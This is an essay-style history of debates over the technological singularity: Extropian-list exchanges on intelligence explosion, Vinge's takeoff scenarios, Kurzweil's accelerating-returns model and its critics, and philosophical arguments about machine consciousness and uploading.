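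In his post, Kitchen gave a way to estimate *k*. He observed that computers were already helping to design their successors by laying out and simulating circuits. The number of designers had also grown considerably. If the doubling time had stayed at about two years despite this extra effort, each doubling must have taken more effort than the last, so *k* was above 1.

How far *k* is above 1 depends on what counts as effort. If only the number of designers matters, and it grew by 15 percent a year, then *k* is about 1.3 and computing speed becomes infinite in about six years, not much later than Yudkowsky thought. But if better tools also made each designer faster, almost as quickly as the chips improved, *k* is close to 2 or even above it. Kitchen leaned toward the second view. He expected intelligent machines to produce a curve much like the existing one, with a constant but possibly shorter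 doubling time.

In the same thread, Leitl (1996) disputed the starting assumption, saying that computing power had stopped doubling every two years and that memory was hardly getting faster. He was too pessimistic about chips, which kept improving rapidly for years. But he also distinguished a mathematical singularity from the technological one, which he took to mean a future too different to predict. By that definition, a singularity does not require infinite computing power, so Yudkowsky's sum is not needed.

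Hanson returned to the essay in September 1998, calling it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He asked whose effort was supposed to set the pace. If it was all of humanity's, the tripling of world population since 1930 should have shortened the doubling time to match, but it had not. If it was hardware researchers', the same objection applied, because he believed their numbers had grown over half a century without a proportional speedup, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

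This last point is weaker than it looks. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up work less than doubling how fast they think, because a larger team duplicates work and has to coordinate. There are many historical examples of growing research teams but none of people who think a thousand times faster, so the evidence Hanson wanted could not have settled the question.

Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he had meant the sum to illustrate positive feedback, and conceded that it did not describe a plausible situation. He thought the real process would be more abrupt, because the sum left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. He claimed only a good amateur's grasp of the first two, and relied on Drexler's assurances about fast hardware.

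Yudkowsky's confidence ultimately rested on his belief in his own ability. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years. Asked in effect why he believed in the singularity, he wrote, "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He added that others might be able to as well. Hanson could test an argument about doubling times against the history of computing, but he had no way to test this one. The two men resumed the quarrel in 2008 in a blog debate that they and colleagues later turned into a book.

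### What was Vinge claiming?

The 1998 exchange over the essay was a minor part of a larger debate that Hanson had organized to clarify Vinge's own view. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the concept properly. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler. Thirteen did, Vinge responded, and anyone on the Extropian list could join in from September 6 to 20.

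Much of the argument was about whether the future would be unknowable. In his invited comment, Bostrom separated that claim from two others, that progress would become extremely fast and that superintelligence would arrive. He accepted that these two might be true but doubted that the future would be unknowable. He argued that a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it unless they made a serious mistake, so people who knew those values could predict a good deal about the outcome. He added that a superintelligence could in principle have the sole purpose of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, although he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a superintelligence.

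Finney argued that people might be able to predict the few things about posthumans that matter most to us without following their thoughts, even if, as a popular comparison had it, posthumans will be to us as we are to insects. Insects don't understand anything, he argued, but their simple model of the world often works on people. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, some of whom really are trying to catch it. Lice and cockroaches do very well around us.

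Finney's argument works against the claim of total unknowability, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Insects adapted to their surroundings through natural selection over many generations, and we see only the ones that survived. People facing a superintelligence might have only one generation to adapt.

Michael Lorrey, another member, suggested that the singularity is a horizon that recedes as people become more intelligent, so they never reach it. Vinge agreed that it might look that way to someone who became superhuman. He still preferred "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee or a goldfish and a human. He also doubted that someone who went through the change would still be the same person. He compared it to an embryo becoming a child, which is hard to describe as the embryo moving along to better things.

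Hanson thought timing was the central issue. He expected most thoughtful people to accept that our descendants, given a billion years, might create superhuman minds and a world we can hardly imagine. Vinge's radical claim was that most of this would happen within a few years of the first such minds, which might be only decades away. Vinge still supported this mainly by analogy with evolution, in which faster simulation brings faster progress. Hanson read this as a claim that progress speeds up with processor speed. He objected that economic growth had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in growth.

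Finney replied that computers might not make much difference until they passed some threshold, because their total power was still small compared with that of human brains, though Moore's law would reverse that within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then, if computing power drove the economy and kept growing at its present rate, output might double every two years. He was not sure this was fast enough to match what Vinge had described.

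The scenario that Hanson offered as a disappointment would still be much faster than past economic growth. In *Is a Singularity Just Around the Corner?*, a paper for the association's new journal, Hanson (1998) estimated that over the last few centuries population had doubled about every 70 years and consumption per person about every 35, which together imply that the economy doubled about every 23 years on average. Bostrom puts the doubling time of the world economy in modern times at about fifteen years. Growth in Hanson's scenario would be about seven times as fast as that.

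On September 16, Hanson forwarded a post in which Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and once it existed, it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The post is much milder than the 1993 essay. Vinge gave no date, didn't say how fast events would move, and wrote "less understandable" instead of "unknowable".

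Vinge then divided the future into three cases: no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. This is an early use of terms still common in arguments about AI, though he did not define them in the post. Hanson's invited comment had already quoted Vinge on a "soft take-off" lasting about a century, and in 2005 Vinge described a hard takeoff that might take only days. A ten-year transition is far from both, so the two terms leave out much of what people now disagree about.

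Vinge also ranked the possibilities, while calling it foolish to bet on them. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff in a system of many small processes spread across a network. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification, the route he had favored in 1993, tied for third with "Metaman", the idea that humanity and its machines are merging into a single global organism, probably with a gentle takeoff. He gave no probabilities, but the ranking shows that he took failure more seriously than many of his readers did. The difficulty of managing complex software also made his 1993 dates shaky.

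About half an hour later, Hanson conceded with the words "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough to focus a discussion, and now concluded that Vinge just meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about when this would happen and how fast things would then move, but he did not count them as part of the concept and was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

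That was slightly unfair, since Vinge had offered his analogy with evolution earlier in the same debate. But the analogy didn't include a figure for how much faster progress would become, so nobody could check it against the record as Hanson had checked Yudkowsky's calculation. Yudkowsky thought Vinge was right but made a similar complaint. In a message that Hanson (1998) quoted, he wrote that Vinge's view was too abstract to debate until somebody supplied a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge.

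Yudkowsky also wrote a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible, in which a mathematician, a nanotechnologist and an economist each see the singularity in terms of their own profession. He included himself as a "cognitive engineer" who loved intelligence and therefore exalted the singularity above everything else. On the same day, he assured Hanson that leading figures such as Moravec and Drexler also believed in a "strong" singularity. Hanson asked whether they all meant the same thing by it, and why he could find no coherent published analysis if so many people agreed.

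## Ray Kurzweil's case for exponential progress and the replies to it

In 1998, Hanson asked why he could find no coherent published analysis of the singularity. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, soon published one with equations and dates, and it reached far more people than the Extropian list had. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* was a best-seller that revived the debate about machine intelligence, according to the profile *Kurzweil's law* (2001). Kurzweil set out the argument and its mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and in 2005 he expanded it into *The Singularity Is Near*, a book of more than 600 pages. Four months later, he told ACM Ubiquity (2006), a computing magazine, that the book was in its fourth printing and had reached number one in science and in philosophy on Amazon.

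Kurzweil was already well known. The introduction to *The Singularity*, an interview with him on the website Edge, describes him as the principal developer of the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind. He took up forecasting partly for business reasons. He explained that an invention has to make sense when it is finished, and by then the world has usually moved on by three or four years. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives a more personal motive. After his father died of a heart attack at 57, Kurzweil spent some time thinking about how to bring the dead back to life.

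### A chain of S-curves

The *law of accelerating returns* is Kurzweil's claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially. He argued that each stage produces better tools for the next, so the next takes less time. The first steps of evolution, such as primitive cells, took billions of years, but *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. Early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By 2001, he thought, a comparable change took only a few years.

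No single technology can keep improving exponentially. A new method improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit, so its progress follows an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil called each method a *paradigm* and counted five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, and he expected it to end by 2019, when the features of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. Engineers would then move to a sixth, probably circuits built in three dimensions.

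Whether a chain of S-curves produces exponential growth depends on how much each paradigm raises the ceiling and how long it lasts. If each one raises the ceiling a thousandfold and lasts twenty years, computing power doubles about every two years on average, though the pace varies within each paradigm. If each paradigm instead raised the ceiling by a fixed amount, progress would be only linear, and if each successor took longer to arrive, growth would fall steadily behind an exponential. The case for exponential growth therefore depends on the historical record.

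Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the computing speed that $1,000 would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He liked to compare a cell phone with the computer he had shared as a student at MIT, which took up half a building. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he estimated that a dollar now bought a billion times as much computation, and he expected another billionfold gain within 25 years.

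This is impressive evidence about computers, but it includes only four changes of paradigm. The New York Review of Books, in its review of the 1999 book, cited Kurzweil's assurance that another technology would take over from silicon "without missing a beat" and pointed out that he had invented the law behind this assurance.

His claims about technology in general are much harder to check. He wrote that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001, because the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives roughly that figure, since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years. A bigger problem is that Kurzweil measured overall progress by how quickly one paradigm shift follows another, and there is no agreed list of paradigm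 shifts.

### Knowledge and computing power

The main quantities in Kurzweil's mathematical model are *V*, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The constants c₁, c₂ and so on set the scale.

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, because better computers help people design the next ones: dW/dt = c₂V.
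3. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own size.
4. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Knowledge grows exponentially, and computing power grows with it.

This gives a constant doubling time, but the doubling time in his data got shorter. He therefore added *N*, the resources that society spends on computing, and assumed that they also grow exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge then accumulates at the rate dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W. The growth rate itself grows exponentially, and Kurzweil called the result double exponential growth.

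The 2001 essay makes an algebra mistake here. Its final formula has the form (C^(at))^(bt), which equals C^(abt²), so its growth rate rises only linearly. Kurzweil (2005) gave a double exponential version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The appendix also considers hyperbolic equations such as dW/dt = W², which Kurzweil rejected because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

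Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that growth rates would remain finite but would look infinite to people with present-day minds, so his singularity is not one in the mathematical sense. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he meant the word to suggest the event horizon around a black hole. Unlike Vinge, he thought people could say a good deal about what lay beyond the singularity.

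The model leaves out human researchers. In 1910 calculating machines did little to design their successors, yet computing power was already doubling every three years. People must have done nearly all of the design work, so the curve's fit to the early data does not show that Kurzweil's feedback loop produced the growth. The second step also assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, an assumption Hanson had questioned on the Extropian list.

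### From one brain to 2029 and 2045

To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil needed to know how much computing a brain does. He counted 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and assumed that each connection performs 200 calculations a second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

That is 2,000 times Moravec's estimate of ten trillion. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil lowered his figure to about 10¹⁶, the power needed to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Simulating the details of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹.

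Kurzweil then fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data. In his formula, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). The formula gives the following results.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Equivalent in brains, at 10¹⁶ each | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | one four-millionth | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1 | 11 months |
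| 2029 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 120 | 10 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 240 million | 8 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 14 billion | 8 months |

As with Moravec's dates, mistakes about the brain have little effect on Kurzweil's. If a brain needed 10¹⁹ calculations a second instead of 10¹⁶, the date for matching it with $1,000 of computing would move only from 2023 to 2031. Mistakes about the growth curve matter more. For example, Kurzweil assumed that from 2000 onward computers would mostly do neural-network calculations, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that the dates would slip by about six years without that assumption.

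The formula gives 2023 as the date for affordable hardware. Kurzweil also expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires convincing people in conversation that it is human, but that date does not come from the formula. He agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain. He predicted that scanners would improve exponentially until robots the size of blood cells could map the brain from inside, and that researchers would turn the results into working models. In the 2005 book, he expected effective models of human intelligence in the mid-2020s and a machine that could pass the test a few years later. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on the 2029 date.

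*The Singularity Is Near* dates the singularity to 2045 and describes it as "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". Kurzweil claimed that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. He expected people to merge with this intelligence and thought the resulting civilization would still be human.

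Kurzweil predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. He estimated that the human race, at ten billion brains, performs 10²⁶ calculations a second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the late 2040s. The world already spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000, so a year's spending would buy the equivalent of a billion human races. By his own formula, this happens near the end of 2048, and the figure for 2045 is only about 24 million.

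The year 2045 marks the point on the curve where Kurzweil judged there would be enough computing to transform human life, and the curve itself does not change there. The sixteen-year wait after 2029 is also odd, because he wrote that a machine with human-level intelligence would "necessarily soar past it". If such machines could take over computer design, as Good and Yudkowsky expected, progress might depart from the old trend well before 2045. Kurzweil could answer that his model already includes computers helping to design computers, but the model treats the arrival of machines that can do the whole job as an ordinary part of the trend.

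### Objections to the trend

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, has been Kurzweil's most persistent critic on whether progress follows an exponential curve. Fisher and Severini note that some of the data in *The Singularity Is Near* came from Modis's research. Modis (2006) called the book unscientific in his review, *The Singularity Myth*, and later complained that Kurzweil had failed to verify data and estimate uncertainties.

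In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argued that natural growth follows a *logistic* curve and never stays exponential. On a logistic curve, the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth achieved so far and to the growth still to come. Rabbits in a fenced field, for example, multiply quickly while grass is plentiful and stop when it runs out. Early on, logistic and exponential curves are almost identical. When a logistic process has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 percent above it. A trend can therefore look exponential when only a sevenfold increase remains.

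That is a good reason not to infer endless growth from a good fit. But Modis also claimed to know roughly how much growth was left. He argued that a process below about 10 percent of its final level cannot have a serious effect on society. Computers already had such an effect, so by this rule they had at most about a fourteenfold increase ahead of them. His own example of Moore's law contradicts the rule. Personal computers were already changing offices in 1990, and the number of transistors on a chip, doubling every two years, grew a thousandfold over the next twenty years.

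In a reply printed after Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said he had made the same point about S-curves himself. He argued that Moore's law would level off, but that calculations per second per dollar had kept growing through one paradigm after another, with no sign of slowing. He estimated from the physics of computation that they could still grow by a factor of trillions.

Modis had anticipated part of this when he argued that a chain of small S-curves fits inside a larger one, which also levels off. Kurzweil called the point irrelevant, but it deserved a better answer. A physical limit trillions of times away leaves room for more paradigms, but engineers might not find them on time, or nobody might be able to afford them.

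The two men also disagreed about which data were relevant. Modis found that a logistic curve fitted US economic output about three times better than an exponential, and predicted that growth would slow progressively from 2013. Kurzweil replied that economic output, car accidents and AIDS cases had nothing to do with his thesis, which concerned information technology. In 2001, however, he had written that the law "applies to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". His model also depends on the economy, because its double exponential requires ever larger spending on computing, and that spending can outgrow the economy for a long time but not forever. In the 2005 appendix he linked this spending to an exponentially growing economy.

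Critics often accuse Kurzweil of using evidence selectively. A sympathetic reviewer wrote in *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* that plenty of technologies had violated the law and that Kurzweil did not mention them, and a commenter asked for three examples.

Modis's own evidence has a similar weakness, because it depends on which events are counted as milestones. For *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he took 27 milestones in the history of the universe, assumed all were equally important, and measured the complexity each one added by how soon the next one followed. The fitted logistic curve reached its midpoint in about 1990, after which change should slow. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis added that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared.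 The logistic curve puts the next one around 2033. Counting the smartphone or recent neural networks as milestones would give a different result.

Logistic forecasts also require estimating a ceiling before growth reaches it. In 2005 Modis concluded that internet use in the United States had leveled off at 72 percent of the population. Twenty years later, Fisher and Severini put it at around 92 percent and still rising.

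The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues raised a different challenge to the trend in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). They measured *research productivity*, the growth that a given amount of research produces. Fisher and Severini report that it may be halving about every 13 years across the economy, in which case research effort would have to double over the same period to keep growth steady. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

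Hanson had asked the Extropians for figures like these in 1998. Research effort rose eighteenfold over the roughly 21 doublings in that period, so each doubling took, on average, about 1.15 times as much effort as the one before. That is well below the factor of 2 at which Yudkowsky's runaway would fail. Counting better design tools as effort, as Kitchen did, would raise the figure.

The finding is a more serious problem for Kurzweil's model. If discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates, so that the rate of discovery is c₂NV divided by W^b, with *b* positive, knowledge no longer grows as a double exponential. In the long run it grows as e^((c₄/b)t), an ordinary exponential whose speed depends on how fast resources grow. If resources double every ten years and *b* is one fifth, computing power doubles every two years. If resources stop growing, the growth rate of computing power falls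 toward zero. Kurzweil treated rising investment as an extra source of acceleration, but in this version even ordinary exponential growth depends on it.

This does not mean progress in computing must soon stop. The supply of human researchers cannot keep doubling every 13 years indefinitely, but machines that could do research would remove that limit. The objection is therefore strongest for the period before such machines exist and leaves open what would happen afterward.

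### Objections to the step from computing power to intelligence

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in "The Singularity Isn't Near" (MIT Technology Review, October 2011) that even if hardware kept improving, the software would not be ready by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out their reasoning in steps.

1. Human-level AI requires software as well as hardware.
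2. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are only beginning to understand cognition, and their progress is irregular and does not appear to be accelerating exponentially.
4. Duplicating a brain requires much of the same understanding, because a scan does not reveal how the parts behave.
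5. AI research seems far from building an equivalent from scratch, and it is not improving exponentially either.

Allen and Greaves called the main obstacle the *complexity brake*, meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* includes their point that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight.

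In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained within days that his critics had apparently not read the book whose title they were parodying, since they cited only his 2001 essay. One of the two answers he had already given to their main point was that brain science had itself become an information technology. In a letter to the magazine *Commentary*, he wrote that reverse engineering of the brain was at an early point on an exponential curve, and that his expectation of learning the brain's principles within a quarter-century was conservative. This argument is convincing for scanners, whose resolution can be measured, but less so for understanding, because data can double every year without theories improving at the same rate.

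The other answer was that the brain's design cannot be very complicated, because the instructions for building it fit in the genome. In the 2001 essay Kurzweil estimated that the genome holds about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, which leaves about 100 million bytes for the brain, roughly the size of Microsoft Word. The argument suggests that the brain contains a lot of repetition. But a short description can be very hard to find or understand, and the genome produces a brain only in combination with a living cell and a developing body. Kurzweil himself thought experience then multiplies the brain's complexity more than ten million times.

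AI Impacts objected that Allen and Greaves offered too little evidence that progress would be too slow. Showing that a field will miss a particular date requires measuring how fast it is moving and how far it has to go, not just saying that progress is slow and the goal is distant.

Developers made rapid progress without first understanding the brain. Programs such as ChatGPT grew out of neural network designs from the 1950s and 1960s, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*. This is the third of Allen and Greaves's routes, and they had underestimated it. Kurzweil was also wrong about the main route, because he had put most of his hopes in reverse-engineering the brain. But in his 2001 essay he also proposed training large neural networks to understand language and then having them read all the world's literature, which is much closer to what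 happened.

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, accepted that machines would surpass people but doubted that runaway self-improvement would follow. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) adapted Vinge's example of the dog, arguing that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He also distinguished being good at a task from being good at improving oneself. Neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech, but this had not helped them improve their own training methods, and people still had to do that work. This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it is not a reason to expect the same limit in a system whose task is AI research.

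Walsh's argument from diminishing returns is more general. AI systems often improve quickly at first and then get stuck. If each gain is half the last, a machine can improve itself forever without doubling its intelligence, as in Good's loop when the ratio between gains is below one. Kurzweil's S-curves suggest a reply, since another method may replace one that stops improving. Deep learning, whose progress Walsh praised, had overtaken older approaches to speech recognition and computer vision. But somebody has to find each new method, and Walsh thought the problems might get harder faster than the systems get better.

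Kurzweil had some evidence that software can improve as fast as hardware. In his reply to Modis he cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. But everyone could agree on what counted as solving that problem, and programmers only had to do it faster, whereas general intelligence has no comparable measure.

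Walsh pointed out that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. If test scores rise only with the logarithm of computing power, as in Vinge's counterpoint to Moore's law, exponential growth in computing produces a steady rise in scores, not an explosion. Machines rising steadily could still surpass human intelligence, as Walsh expected. He predicted superhuman AI in thirty or forty years, between 2046 and 2056. The earlier date is one year after Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

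## Whether the machines would be conscious

Forecasts like Kurzweil's and Walsh's are about what machines will be able to do. Many people in the movement also expected machines to be conscious, meaning that they would have experiences. Kurzweil put this claim in the title of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where "spiritual" meant conscious. The two claims are easy to confuse because people have both intelligence and experiences, but a machine might be more intelligent than any person without having any experiences. Philosophers call a being that acts as if it were conscious but has no experiences a *zombie*. In 2006, Kurzweil debated the computer scientist David Gelernter at MIT on whether superintelligent machines would have to be zombies (KurzweilAI, *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness*, 2006).

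Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that can design better machines, and a design works equally well whether or not its designer felt anything. The philosopher David Chalmers made this explicit in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He measured intelligence entirely by behavior and pointed out that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious".

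Uploading is more complicated because only some of its uses require the upload to be conscious. In a 1994 article for Extropy, Hanson imagined a market in which investors pay to create uploads of skilled workers, such as contract lawyers. He argued that an upload would have to act like the original brain, and therefore as if it had feelings, so many people would believe it did. Acting this way is enough for an economy of uploads, but not for somebody who hopes to live on as one. That person will not have survived if the upload feels nothing, or if it is conscious but is somebody else.

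### A person as a pattern

Moravec wanted uploading to count as survival, because he thought superintelligent machines would otherwise leave people out of everything interesting. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) describes a *body identity* view, on which a person lasts only as long as the same body does. Moravec instead held the *pattern identity* view, that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly." On this view, a person survives if the process continues on other machinery.

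Moravec used his robot surgeon to make this believable. In this version, the surgeon replaces the brain about 100 neurons at a time. The patient stays awake and tests each replacement with a button that switches between the neurons and their simulation.

The button test would expose only a faulty simulation, which would send the wrong signals to the rest of the brain. A perfect simulation would send exactly the signals that the neurons would have sent, so the patient would report no difference even if some experience had disappeared.

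Moravec accepted what his view implies about duplicates. He compared a person to the message "I am not jelly", which remains one message however many copies exist. If a machine made two copies of someone and one was destroyed immediately, he thought the person would still exist in the other, but that destroying one after the copies had lived apart for a year would be murder. Someone with a recent backup might still fear death instinctively, which he called an "evolutionary hangover". His position is consistent, but the copy facing destruction could reasonably object that the other copy's future is no use to him.

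Kurzweil was less sure. In his 2001 essay, he compared himself to the pattern water makes around rocks in a stream, which lasts although the water is always changing. He then raised a problem for this view.

1. Suppose somebody scans Kurzweil while he sleeps and builds a perfect copy. The copy is not Kurzweil, because he is still there and may not even know about it.
2. Destroying the original would not turn the copy into him, so it would be the end of him.
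3. Gradually replacing his neurons with artificial ones has the same result, a new Kurzweil and no old one. That would be the end of him too.
4. But his body already replaces its own particles all the time. By the same reasoning, he is constantly becoming someone else.

Kurzweil (2002), in *Who am I?*, revisited the puzzle and left it unsolved. The third step is the most doubtful, because two processes can end with the same arrangement of parts but have different histories, and survival may depend on the history.

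He was more confident that people would come to believe machines were conscious. He wrote in 2001 that no objective test can establish whether something is conscious, but he expected machines to claim that they were, to make people laugh and cry, and to "get mad" at anyone who doubted them. He predicted that people would accept the machines' claims because of this behavior, and called this "a political prediction, not a philosophical argument".

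### Searle's chess room

The philosopher John Searle had already attacked this prediction in his April 1999 review of Kurzweil's book for The New York Review of Books. Searle accepted all of Kurzweil's forecasts about computing power for the sake of argument, but said they were irrelevant to consciousness. He adapted his best-known thought experiment, the Chinese Room of 1980, to chess.

1. A man who doesn't know chess sits in a locked room. He receives symbols that mean nothing to him but represent positions on a chessboard.
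2. He looks them up in a rule book and passes back other symbols, which represent moves. If the book is good enough, he wins.
3. He still doesn't understand chess.
4. A computer running the same program has nothing to go on that he lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle also accused Kurzweil of confusing simulation with duplication. He saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious than to expect a simulated stomach to digest a pizza. He did not accept a machine's own claim to be conscious as evidence either, since he could already program his computer to print "I am conscious".

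Kurzweil answered in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed that May. He argued that the man is only the central processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would need to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. He also said that he was proposing more than a simulation of the brain, a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of it, and that a properly designed artificial stomach really could digest the pizza.

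Searle replied that "functionally equivalent" could mean producing the same outputs or also producing the same conscious experiences. A pocket calculator gives the same answers to sums as a person but does not have the conscious thoughts that go with them. An artificial stomach is a real replacement because it breaks down food. By the same standard, an artificial brain would have to produce experiences, and whether it would was the point in dispute. Searle added that the whole system, like the man in the Chinese room, has no way to get from the symbols to their meaning.

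Kurzweil's comparison with neurons is a good answer to the fourth step, because a whole can have abilities that its parts lack. But it doesn't show that this particular whole understands anything. Searle was also less hostile to machines than Kurzweil suggested. He accepted that a machine made of other materials could in principle be conscious, as long as it had the brain's power to cause consciousness. But he also thought scientists had very little idea how the brain does this, so nobody could check whether a given machine met his condition.

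Moravec also wrote to the magazine. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, he estimated that a man following rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce each second of intelligent conversation. He argued that Searle was looking for the understanding in the wrong place, because it would be in the changing pattern of symbols on a huge amount of paper. He suggested that a system gains an inner life when it can attribute beliefs and feelings to others and then attributes them to itself.

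Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had objected elsewhere that if a mind is only a pattern under some interpretation, a suitable interpretation could find one in the moving particles of a rock. Moravec accepted this, but replied that a counterintuitive implication does not refute an idea. But if even rocks contain minds in this sense, the fact that an upload also contains one should not reassure a person about to be uploaded.

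### Chalmers on replacing neurons

Searle's pizza example supports his conclusion only if consciousness, like digestion, cannot be produced by simulating it. Chalmers observed that a simulated computer is a computer, although a simulated rainstorm is not wet. He called properties like being a computer *organizational invariants*, meaning that any system with the same pattern of causes and effects has them, whatever it is made of. He argued that consciousness is also an organizational invariant, contrary to *biological* theories, which hold that only biological systems can be conscious.

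His argument starts with a procedure like Moravec's. A surgeon replaces a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behavior never changes. The person's consciousness must then disappear suddenly, fade or remain.

If consciousness disappears suddenly, a single neuron, or even part of one, makes the difference between full experience and none. Chalmers thought this extremely unlikely. If consciousness fades, the person might at some stage see only in black and white while still talking about colors and believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers doubted that a conscious person could be so badly wrong about their own experience. He concluded that consciousness most probably remains throughout, and that a complete upload would therefore be conscious.

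This is a better argument than Moravec's button because it spells out what would have to be true if the patient's report were wrong. But it still depends on the reader finding those possibilities hard to believe. The artificial parts would produce the same words as the neurons whether or not the experience had faded, so anyone who thinks experience depends on biology should expect it to fade unnoticed. Chalmers accepted that it was logically possible for the procedure to turn everyone into zombies, but predicted that few people would take the idea seriously once they had friends and relatives with partly artificial brains.

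Chalmers's argument also applies only to machines organized like a brain, and it assumes that an artificial part can copy everything relevant that a neuron does. Today's language models are not copies of brains. The argument gives a reason to doubt that silicon rules out consciousness, but it doesn't show that these models are conscious.

### Surviving an upload

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original. Chalmers pointed out that a perfect twin would share his organization and kinds of experience, but he would still be dead if somebody killed him and the twin lived on. He therefore treated survival as a separate question from consciousness and gave an argument on each side.

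In the pessimistic argument, someone copies the brain of a man called Dave into a computer without harming him. The copy, DigiDave, is not Dave, because Dave is still there. Destroying Dave's brain would not seem to turn the copy into him. In the optimistic argument, a surgeon replaces 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Dave seems to survive each replacement, so he should survive all of them. He should also survive if the process takes hours or seconds, or, at the limit, if the upload is instant.

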